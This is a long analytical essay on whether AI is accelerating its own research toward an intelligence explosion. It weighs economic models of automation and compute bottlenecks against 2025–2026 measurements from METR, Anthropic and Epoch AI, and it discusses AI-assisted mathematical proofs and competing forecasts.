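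Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how well thinking can replace computing power. In their main model, the two are strong substitutes, so a lab with more thinkers could make do with fewer experiments, perhaps by choosing them better. Their alternative model accounts for frontier experiments becoming more demanding as models grow. Its estimated elasticity of substitution is about 0, meaning that extra thinking achieves little without extra computers. Neither estimate is firm, because Whitfill and Wu had limited data on wages and research computing.

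The disagreement is largely about whether small experiments are good enough. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that algorithms for a model's initial training have improved by about 2.5 times a year at the largest scale but only 1.5 times at small scale. This suggests that some improvements pay off only in large models, which would hinder a loop with a fixed stock of computers. Another possible explanation is that AI companies kept buying more computers, so they had little reason to look for improvements that work without them.

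Cunningham and colleagues also propose a test for whether the loop can sustain itself. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points, and in the past each such doubling has required roughly twice the research effort. For the loop to keep accelerating without outside help, a 4.5-point improvement in AI would therefore have to at least double research effort, or raise it by roughly 15% per point.

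Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain is about 9% per point. Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that Claude made them four times as productive. In early 2025, when the newest Claude model scored 16 points lower, estimates of AI's effect on engineering productivity varied and showed no clear gain. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, whereas 15% per point would have made the engineers about nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is probably too high. They conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough, but that the gain per point has been rising and could pass the threshold.

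To run away, the loop would also have to stay past the threshold. If AI improves only one of two processes that a model needs, the other soon accounts for most of the computing cost. The bottleneck formula applies here too, with computing costs in place of days. Some improvements also have a natural limit. For example, if code already uses its chip at 50% efficiency, engineers can at most double its speed. Such progress might come in spurts, each of which looks at first like the start of a runaway.

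Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to measuring research effort by a single number, because doing so implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power.

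A software-only explosion needs both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, machines can do far more work, but the tasks that people still do limit progress. If only capability improves, the same computers have to cover more tasks. For example, a lab whose computers can do the work of 1,000 researchers still has only 1,000 machine researchers when they can do 99% of the tasks instead of 50%.

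Aghion and colleagues assume that automation advances by a fixed percentage each year, while Tadepalli ties its pace to AI progress. Better AI shrinks the human share of the work, which speeds up AI progress and shrinks that share further. This loop can run away even though people always have some tasks left.

Tadepalli also allows researchers to make up for a shortage of one kind of work with another, to a limited extent. This matters more than it may seem. If σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, the ceiling on research, relative to people working alone, is

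(1 / (1 − s))^(1/(1−σ))

When σ is 0, this is the ceiling from the bottleneck formula, which is 10 when machines can do 90% of the work. When σ is 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, the ceiling rises to about 370. But a lab could reach that ceiling only with unlimited machine work, so efficiency also matters.

Tadepalli tests the conditions by estimating how much each doubling of total past research achieves. For capability, each doubling has to raise the ceiling at least twofold. Tadepalli estimates that it raises it about elevenfold, based partly on METR's figures for the length of tasks that AI can complete. For efficiency, each doubling has to make AI at least twice as efficient, and the estimate is 2.1 times. Both estimates are very uncertain. In 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs, both conditions held in 49%, and only efficiency fell short in another 37%. Tadepalli warns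 that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs.

This result is more favorable to a runaway than the one from Cunningham and colleagues, but both can be right because they answer different questions. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI in 2026 already adds enough to research. Tadepalli asks whether past trends would produce an explosion if they continued, by which time people would be doing a much smaller share of the work.

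But Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments. If Whitfill and Wu's alternative model is correct, a lab could meet both of Tadepalli's conditions and still stall. A software-only runaway with people in the loop is therefore possible in theory, but nobody has shown that AI research meets the conditions.

A company that runs short of computers can buy more with the money its AI earns. This adds a second loop that involves many more people, who have to build factories, connect power lines and persuade nearby residents to accept data centers. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026.

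### When people stop adding anything

These models treat human work as scarce but useful, though it can also become useless. In his 1993 essay, Vinge recommended letting teams of people and computers play in chess tournaments. Programs could already beat almost everyone, and he thought a person using one might play better still. Such teams did outplay machines alone, but only briefly.

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analyzed 106 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. According to MIT Sloan's account of the research, combinations worked best on tasks where people outperformed AI and on tasks that involved creating content. The studies came out between January 2020 and June 2023, according to the abstract on The Living Library, and AI has improved so much since then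 that the experiments are now mainly of historical interest.

Combining people and AI worked much better in the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*. Researchers compared more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 realistic cases. Mixed groups were more accurate than medical professionals or AI systems alone because people and machines made different mistakes, which tended to cancel out.

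Arithmetic shows how both findings can be true. Suppose three doctors are each right in 80% of cases, and their mistakes are unrelated. A majority vote is right in about 90% of cases. Now replace one doctor with a machine that is right in 99%. The majority is right in about 96% of cases, which is better than any doctor alone but worse than the machine alone. The group would do best to follow the machine even when both doctors disagree with it.

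The same thing happened in chess, with teams of a person and a program. As the programs improved, there were fewer and fewer positions in which the person could find a better move than the program, and the person also had to recognize which positions those were. When the person overruled the program in any other position, the team played a worse move.

Chess is a poor model for some parts of research, though. Its rules define winning, and a program can practice against itself millions of times. Scientists have to choose which questions are worth asking, and they may not find out for years whether they chose well. People could still help make those choices long after machines did everything else better.

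### The Riemann hypothesis and 3-SAT

Mathematics is somewhere between the two. A computer can check a proof as reliably as it can check a chess move, but someone has to come up with an approach. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

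*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a note in which Alpöge describes how he and Claude divided the work. He wanted to combine two quite different ideas that already worked together in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to a similar situation in the real problem. From then on, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". One step uses a chain of mathematical constructions called theta lifts, and Claude suggested how long the chain should be. Alpöge expected that one line to make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". His timeline covers 41 days, from a result that OpenAI announced on October 6 to the full proof.

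This is close to what Licklider had in mind, with a person setting the direction and a machine working out the consequences. But the machine also produced the surprising ideas, which Licklider had expected to come from people during the partnership. Only another attempt without Alpöge could show whether his guidance was necessary or merely saved time.

Checking the proof took much less time than understanding it. Alpöge released it as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all his computer checks had succeeded by the day after the release. A day later, he was still writing a guide for human readers with the help of three AI systems. The guide was 265 pages long and still relied on the Lean proof for thirteen statements he had not yet fully explained in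 ordinary mathematics.

In the bottleneck formula, checking has moved to the machines' share of the work, while understanding is still mostly in the human share. AI can go straight on to the next discovery if that only needs a correct theorem, but if a person first has to understand why the theorem is true, research will go only as fast as people can understand the proofs.

A month before the Riemann proof, a Claude model made a major discovery on its own about a problem called 3-SAT. The problem is to decide whether a set of true-or-false variables can be given values that satisfy every condition in a list, where each condition involves up to three variables. Trying every combination for n variables takes up to 2ⁿ attempts, so each extra variable doubles the work. Computer scientists had found better methods, but they widely assumed that the time must still grow exponentially with n. Anthropic's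 *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes this with a method whose exponent grows more slowly than n. An internal model found the core of the method on October 16, producing 14 million tokens (roughly, pieces of words) with no human input. Researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation.

People had built the model and supplied the computers, so they were still part of the wider process, but they contributed nothing to the central idea. For that step, s was 1, so the formula had no ceiling.

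Neither discovery closes the loop, because a better theorem does not automatically make better AI. Even the 3-SAT algorithm may not help in practice, since a method that is faster on enormous problems can be slower on the ones people need to solve. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks the methods behind the Riemann proof should generalize to anything one can definitely test, including "make AI better at making AI". He is right that researchers can test a new training method, but a large test takes far more computing power than checking a proof. The success in mathematics shows that AI can do more of the thinking, but labs may still lack the computing power to test its ideas.

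### How capable the machines have to be

The models require quite different levels of capability.

| Model | What the machines must be able to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck formula with a fixed share | Part of the research, at any speed | A single gain with a ceiling |
| Aghion and colleagues, gradual automation | A growing share of the tasks, but never all | Steady exponential growth |
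| Aghion and colleagues, elasticity of 1 | Enough of the tasks, perhaps half | Possible runaway with people still working |
| Aghion and colleagues, full automation | Every research task that people can do | Runaway if φ is above 0 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Enough for each added index point to raise research effort by about 15% | Self-sustaining acceleration |
| Tadepalli | A share of the tasks that grows fast enough as AI improves, with rapid gains in efficiency | Runaway with people still doing essential tasks |

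None of these models requires a machine more intelligent than people. Even full automation takes only machines that can match people at each research task, because growth then comes from adding more machines. Good and Vinge placed the turning point at greater-than-human intelligence, but in these models a runaway could begin earlier, and it would probably lead to superhuman machines soon afterward.

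A practical way to tell whether a system is still augmented intelligence is to remove the people and see how much the work slows down. A modern chess program plays just as well without its human partner. In Tadepalli's model, research would stop altogether without people, even if they were doing only a thousandth of it, because their tasks are essential. An explosion could therefore begin, and go a long way, while it is still augmented intelligence.

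All these models would give the same results whether or not the machines felt anything. Their equations have terms for the tasks machines can do, how efficiently they do them and how many machines there are, but none for sentience.

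## What measurements of 2025 and 2026 show about the loop

The four views predict different things about recent AI research. If accelerating change is itself the singularity, technology should be improving faster than before, whatever the cause, and the effects should eventually reach the whole economy. If people and machines have already started the singularity, AI should also be the reason for the faster progress, and each improvement in AI should help bring about the next. On the intelligence-based definition, research should also need people less and less, until removing them would hardly slow it down. The view that better tools are no evidence of sentience predicts nothing about speed, so measurements of speed can't support or refute it.

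Finding out why progress is faster is much harder than finding out whether it is. AI companies hire more researchers and buy more computers every year, and both would speed up their work even if nobody used AI to do research.

### METR's trials with programmers

A randomized trial can separate the effect of AI from these other causes. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, ran one from February to June 2025 and published it as *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen programmers supplied 246 real tasks, such as bugs to fix, from large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, METR decided at random whether the programmer could use AI, so the tasks with and without AI should have been equally hard on average.

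Tasks took the programmers 19% longer with AI. They had expected it to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

This result comes from a few experts working on code they already knew very well, with tools that are now long out of date. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with more programmers and newer tools. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that many programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. The people who gain most from AI were probably the most likely to refuse, which would make the experiment understate how useful AI is. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who volunteered.

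In the raw results, programmers from the first trial took 18% less time on tasks with AI and new recruits took 4% less, but both estimates were uncertain enough to include no effect. Becker and colleagues call the data unreliable, but after talking to participants, they thought AI was probably speeding programmers up more in early 2026 than a year before.

Such trials are even harder now that some programmers run several AI agents at once. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that this complicates any measure based on time. If a programmer spends an hour supervising four agents on four tasks, it isn't obvious how long each task took.

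The old slowdown is therefore weak evidence about AI research in late 2026. But the programmers' mistake is still a reason for caution, because much of the evidence from inside AI companies is employees' estimates of how much faster they work.

### Anthropic's figures for code and research

Anthropic has published more about its own use of AI than most of its competitors. Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to a securities filing reported in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* gives the same share. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic merged eight times as much code per contributor per day as in 2021–2024. According to the filing, daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level.

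These two multiples show why code is a weak measure of progress. Their baselines differ a little, but together they suggest that output per engineer rose about fivefold between spring and summer. No other evidence suggests that Anthropic's research became five times as fast in those months. Anthropic's own *When AI builds itself* warns that lines of code overstate the gain.

When code takes almost no effort to produce, people ask for code they would not have bothered to write themselves. A blog post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, included a guess that engineers would become less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because much of the extra code would have very little value. A reader objected that good companies hold engineers responsible for what they add to the shared codebase, so its quality would have to have collapsed for this to be true. The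 objection is fair for code that nobody needs, but it applies less well to code that is only slightly useful, such as an extra chart or a tool that saves someone ten minutes a month.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, concludes that if the quality of each line had stayed the same, the eightfold increase would mean researchers were getting more than twice as much done under standard economic models (Kwa 2026). As a simplified example, suppose coding makes up a third of research, and more of it can partly make up for less of the rest, as in the square-root example of the previous section. Eight times as much code then multiplies research output by the cube root of eight, which is two. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions, and the easiest to doubt is that quality stayed the same.

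A large gain in engineering speed can produce a much smaller gain in overall AI progress. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that engineers working 1.6 times as fast make AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Engineering is only part of the human work in AI research, and finding better algorithms also takes computing power for experiments. Better algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of overall progress, and the rest comes from bigger training runs and more data.

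In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed a more direct measure of the loop, the share of the company's AI research and development that is led by AI. Claude led less than 1% of this work in February 2026 and 26% in August, under human supervision. These estimates rely on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

The share rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, but a share of this kind can jump without any sudden change in ability. If a company's projects mostly take between two days and a week, a system that can work reliably for one day will lead almost none of them, while one that can work reliably for four days will lead about half. Only a fourfold increase in ability is needed to raise the share from almost nothing to half, and further improvements will soon add little to the share.

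The ratings also come from models in the same family as the ones they assess, so the raters might share blind spots with those models or rate their work too generously. A consistent bias would distort the trend less than the level, because it would affect both months. But if Anthropic used a newer model to rate the later work, part of the rise could come from the change of rater. Outsiders will be better able to check such numbers if Anthropic follows through on its plan to give independent evaluators access to its internal data.

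### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. They did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyze data.

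METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks, where it is clear what a good answer looks like, about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

The estimate relies on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the same data give figures between 1.1 and 2.9.

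When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives two possible reasons. The index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, making the later rise look steeper than it was. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks than Anthropic does, in which case the lower figure could be the misleading one. So 1.4 is not simply a more cautious version of 1.9.

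A faster rise in scores does not show that AI caused the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) does not explain it. METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for most of the current speedup, perhaps 80%, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If 80% is right and the rate has risen from 1 to 1.9, AI contributes about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without it the rate would have risen only to about 1.2.

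Outsiders can't check how METR reached this conclusion, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other AI developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to say where they depended on evidence it could not show. It also warns that much of the removed evidence has more than one plausible interpretation.

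This makes the finding much weaker than an ordinary scientific result, but stronger than a company's announcement. METR has less reason than Anthropic to exaggerate. It also seems not to have been looking for this answer: Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that the team had not expected a substantial acceleration. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement.)

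Anthropic's private estimates were also higher than its public ones suggested. In August 2026 its Risk Report said that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast (Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) covers the public version). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate in the private version was just under a twofold speedup. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

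The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it to define a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI automation must be a plausible cause. Anthropic said in its securities filing that it might meet the threshold imminently. Ajeya Cotra thinks it already has (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra 2026). Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

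Cotra also works out how much AI must be helping researchers if it has doubled the pace of progress. Progress depends on better algorithms and more training compute. If only the algorithms are improving faster, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for the overall pace to double. Finding better algorithms takes labor and experiments. If the two matter equally and the company has no additional computers for experiments, labor has to grow by a factor equal to the square of that speedup, or between four and nine.

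The easy discoveries also run out sooner when research goes faster. Cotra therefore puts the gain needed by now at perhaps ten times, as if everyone at Anthropic had ten days for each day outside. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve times. The two figures are close, but people can badly misjudge their own productivity, as the 2025 trial showed. Cotra's figure also assumes that AI caused the doubling, so it can't be used as evidence that AI did.

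### Other explanations for the same scores

AI progress has sped up before. According to *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, by the research group Epoch AI, the best score on the group's Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. Epoch AI notes that this coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Developers trained them with much more reinforcement learning than earlier models, a method in which a model practices tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Coding agents were still poor at the time, so few people would credit them with the speedup.

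The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist thinks the same thing may have happened again. In a comment on the long-running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), they point out that the 2024 speedup came mostly from OpenAI's models. Scores for Anthropic's models didn't speed up until late 2025, when they also began to rise about twice as fast. Perhaps Anthropic got the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning later. If coding agents had added a second speedup on top of the first, the leading models should now be improving about four times as fast as before 2024, but they are not.

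This is a strong objection to using the public scores as evidence of a loop, but a weaker one to METR's full conclusion. METR agrees that other factors probably contributed to the speedup in late 2025, and claims only that AI now accounts for most of the speedup. A one-time gain from reinforcement learning should eventually wear off, so the high pace through October 2026 still needs an explanation. METR may have good evidence that AI kept the pace high, but the public has not seen that evidence.

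A single unusually good model could also have produced part of the rise. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored far above its predecessors in early 2026. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic crediting this jump to human research rather than help from AI, and suggests that the model may also have been larger than earlier ones. If so, progress might return to a slower pace once the benefit of the larger size runs out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, tested this idea by redrawing METR's chart. A jump with Mythos also fits the data well if scores then rise 1.63 times as fast as before, but not if the jump is the only change.

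Mowshowitz explains that if we count only public models, one can still argue that there was a step up at Mythos and otherwise no change in pace. Including Anthropic's recent internal models makes this argument hard to maintain and raises the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to 1.9. Someone who follows only public releases may therefore notice an acceleration months after it happens.

The benchmarks are becoming less useful, so the evidence may become less precise as the question becomes more urgent. METR also estimates the length of task an AI can complete in half its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *METR Time Horizons* calculates that this length had been growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and forecasts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. For Mythos Preview, however, METR could only estimate a length of at least 16 hours,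 close to the most its tasks could measure. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

### Better algorithms and the need for computers

A loop that runs on software alone needs AI to improve without a matching increase in computing power. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gives some relevant evidence in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 4, 2026), where he writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, which is less than about five times the usual estimate for GPT-4, released by OpenAI in 2023.

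This agrees with METR's finding that training compute does not explain the acceleration. It also means that a software loop could drive much of the improvement, since most of it comes from discoveries that human or AI researchers can make. But Kaplan's account does not show who made those discoveries. Algorithms were improving quickly before AI could do much research, because the number of human researchers was growing.

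Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible because a new algorithm may reduce the computing power needed for the final training run, even if researchers needed thousands of experiments to find it. Models trained with little computing power therefore don't prove that a company could keep improving them without more computers.

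Kaplan published the figures along with a record of Anthropic's pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had released a similar record and proposed that companies use it to help pace their work. Pretraining loss has the advantage of not depending on a choice of benchmarks, but it leaves out reinforcement learning, so it would miss the kind of progress that nostalgebraist thinks caused the speedup.

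In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), the researcher Tom Davidson breaks the loop into three links. Better AI must provide more research labor, that labor must increase total research effort even if the number of computers stays the same, and that effort must produce better AI. Davidson thinks METR's report is strong evidence for the first link, because a moderate improvement in AI seems to have supplied a great deal of labor.

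The evidence for the second link is weaker. A doubling of the pace without a shortage of computers rules out the most severe bottlenecks, but a shortage could still appear later. On the third link, Davidson observes that if reinforcement learning made progress easier, as skeptics say, then research effort was more productive than people had thought. Skeptics who deny that AI caused the speedup must therefore accept that AI became easier to improve. This is a fair inference about recent years, but research may become harder again, and the earlier ease would not then help sustain a future loop.

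### Computers, revenue and the wider economy

Growth in the supply of computing power has slowed. Epoch AI estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter now grows 2.5-fold a year, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth is still exponential and very fast, but it should have sped up if the loop Altman describes, in which AI earns money that pays for more computers, were already running away. The slowdown is consistent with a physical industry that has to build factories and power plants.

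Newer chips have partly made up for this. In *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (2026), Epoch AI estimates how many AI agents all the chips sold so far could run at once. The estimate more than quadrupled in the year to mid-2026, though Epoch AI expects growth to slow. This capacity matters to the research loop, along with raw computing power, because it limits how much work machine researchers can do.

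AI companies' revenue growth, by contrast, has accelerated. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing at an annualized rate of eightfold. But Todd shows that this need not mean any single company's growth has sped up. OpenAI has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grows faster as Anthropic's share of it rises.

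Suppose one company has $9 billion in revenue and triples it every year, while another has $1 billion and multiplies it by ten. Their combined revenue grows 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold in the third, although each company's growth rate is constant. A graph of the total would look like a runaway loop, but its growth rate would level off at tenfold a year, and would stay there only while the second company kept up its pace.

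Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* offers another explanation, that coding agents became good enough for many more customers around the end of 2025. Revenue also jumped when ChatGPT turned a niche technology into a popular product. If so, the acceleration is temporary, and growth will slow once most people who want coding agents have them. The surge in new firms that Stripe reported could have a similar cause.

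So far the economy as a whole shows no sign of a singularity. World output grew by a little over 3% in 2025, according to the International Monetary Fund, fast enough to double in about 20 years. US output per hour rose by between 2% and 3%, faster than in the 2010s but no faster than during the internet boom. From 1995 to 2004 it grew by nearly 3% a year, and many people expected this to continue. Growth then fell to between 1% and 2%, although computers kept improving. Even a clear rise in productivity today might therefore be a one-time gain from a useful technology.

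A loop could be running in AI research even though these statistics show ordinary growth. If an AI company's revenue equals 0.1% of world output and rises eightfold in a year, it adds at most 0.7 percentage points to growth, and less if customers stop buying something else. That would be easy to miss among the effects of wars, trade disputes and changes in interest rates. A second eightfold rise could add more than five points, which would be obvious. So either the statistics will change within a few years or growth in AI revenue will slow sharply.

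### Patel and Erdil

Well-informed people disagree about where this leads. Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), published on November 13, he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason he changed his view.

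Two weeks later, in a debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median estimate for full automation was 2040.

The two forecasts overlap. Erdil gives a 20% chance of superhuman AI within about two years, and if he is right, there is good reason to prepare for an explosion. The forecasts differ mainly on what happens if superhuman AI doesn't arrive that soon. Patel thinks the progress in mathematics will carry over to AI research and then to every other field within about four years. On Erdil's median estimate, the last kinds of human work will take a decade longer.

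Patel is right that mathematics shows how suddenly AI can overtake experts. But unlike a proof, a new way of training models takes large experiments to test, and a new way of running a hospital may need years of trial and error. Progress in mathematics is therefore only partial evidence that AI research will be automated rapidly, and weaker evidence that everything will be.

The METR assessment supports Patel's expectation about AI research more than it supports the later date. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation from it gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extended Anthropic's figures for AI-led research and projected that Claude would lead internal research by mid-2027 and might be close to automating it by the end of that year. Both calculations assume that the trends continue, which someone who expects a one-time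 speedup would deny.

### How to tell a single speedup from a loop

METR compared Anthropic's pace of progress in two periods. Anthropic's scores rose by about 15 points a year in the earlier period and about 29 in the recent one. This comparison can show that the pace has changed, but not whether it will keep changing, so the table shows three ways it could continue.

| Points gained per year | Before | Latest year | Next year | Year after |
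|---|---|---|---|---|
| A temporary jump | 15 | 29 | 15 | 15 |
| A lasting change of pace | 15 | 29 | 29 | 29 |
| A runaway loop | 15 | 29 | 55 | 105 |

All three rows are the same up to the present, but they differ enough in the coming year that even a rough index should be enough to distinguish the first row from the third.

A lasting change of pace is the hardest to interpret. The index is roughly logarithmic, because each doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about the same number of points. A steady 29 points a year is therefore already exponential growth, and a runaway would require the yearly gain to keep rising. But Cotra points out that if ideas get harder to find, AI has to help more and more just to keep the pace at 29. A steady pace might mean that AI gave research a single boost while the companies kept adding people and computers. It might also mean that a loop is running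 but is only strong enough to offset the growing difficulty of the work.

Distinguishing these would require measuring how much each improvement in AI helps. Cunningham and colleagues put the requirement at about 15% more research effort per point. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain in productivity earlier in 2026, and its staff now report about twelvefold. If the two reports were half a year apart, scores rose by some 14 points between them, so productivity rose by about 8% per point. That is well below 15% and no higher than Cunningham and colleagues found before. The calculation is very rough, since it relies on informal reports and assumes that a point on Anthropic's scale equals a point on Epoch AI's. Better surveys could make it much more reliable.

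OpenAI provides another test, because it also has excellent coding agents. If such agents doubled Anthropic's pace, OpenAI's scores should also show a second speedup once its unreleased models are included. If OpenAI's pace has stayed the same since 2024, nostalgebraist's explanation becomes much more likely. METR's lower figure for all developers combined slightly supports that explanation, but it mixes too many companies to be conclusive.

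The most direct evidence would come from an experiment inside a company. Managers could randomly assign similar research teams to use either the newest models or last year's, give each team the same computing power, and compare how much the teams improve an algorithm in three months. METR's second trial suggests that few researchers would volunteer to use the old models, but an employer, unlike an outside evaluator, can assign them. The company would need to repeat the experiment with each new generation of models. If the newest models always gave about the same advantage over their predecessors, AI would be adding steadily to research. A runaway would require that advantage to grow by more than enough to offset the increasing difficulty of the remaining discoveries.
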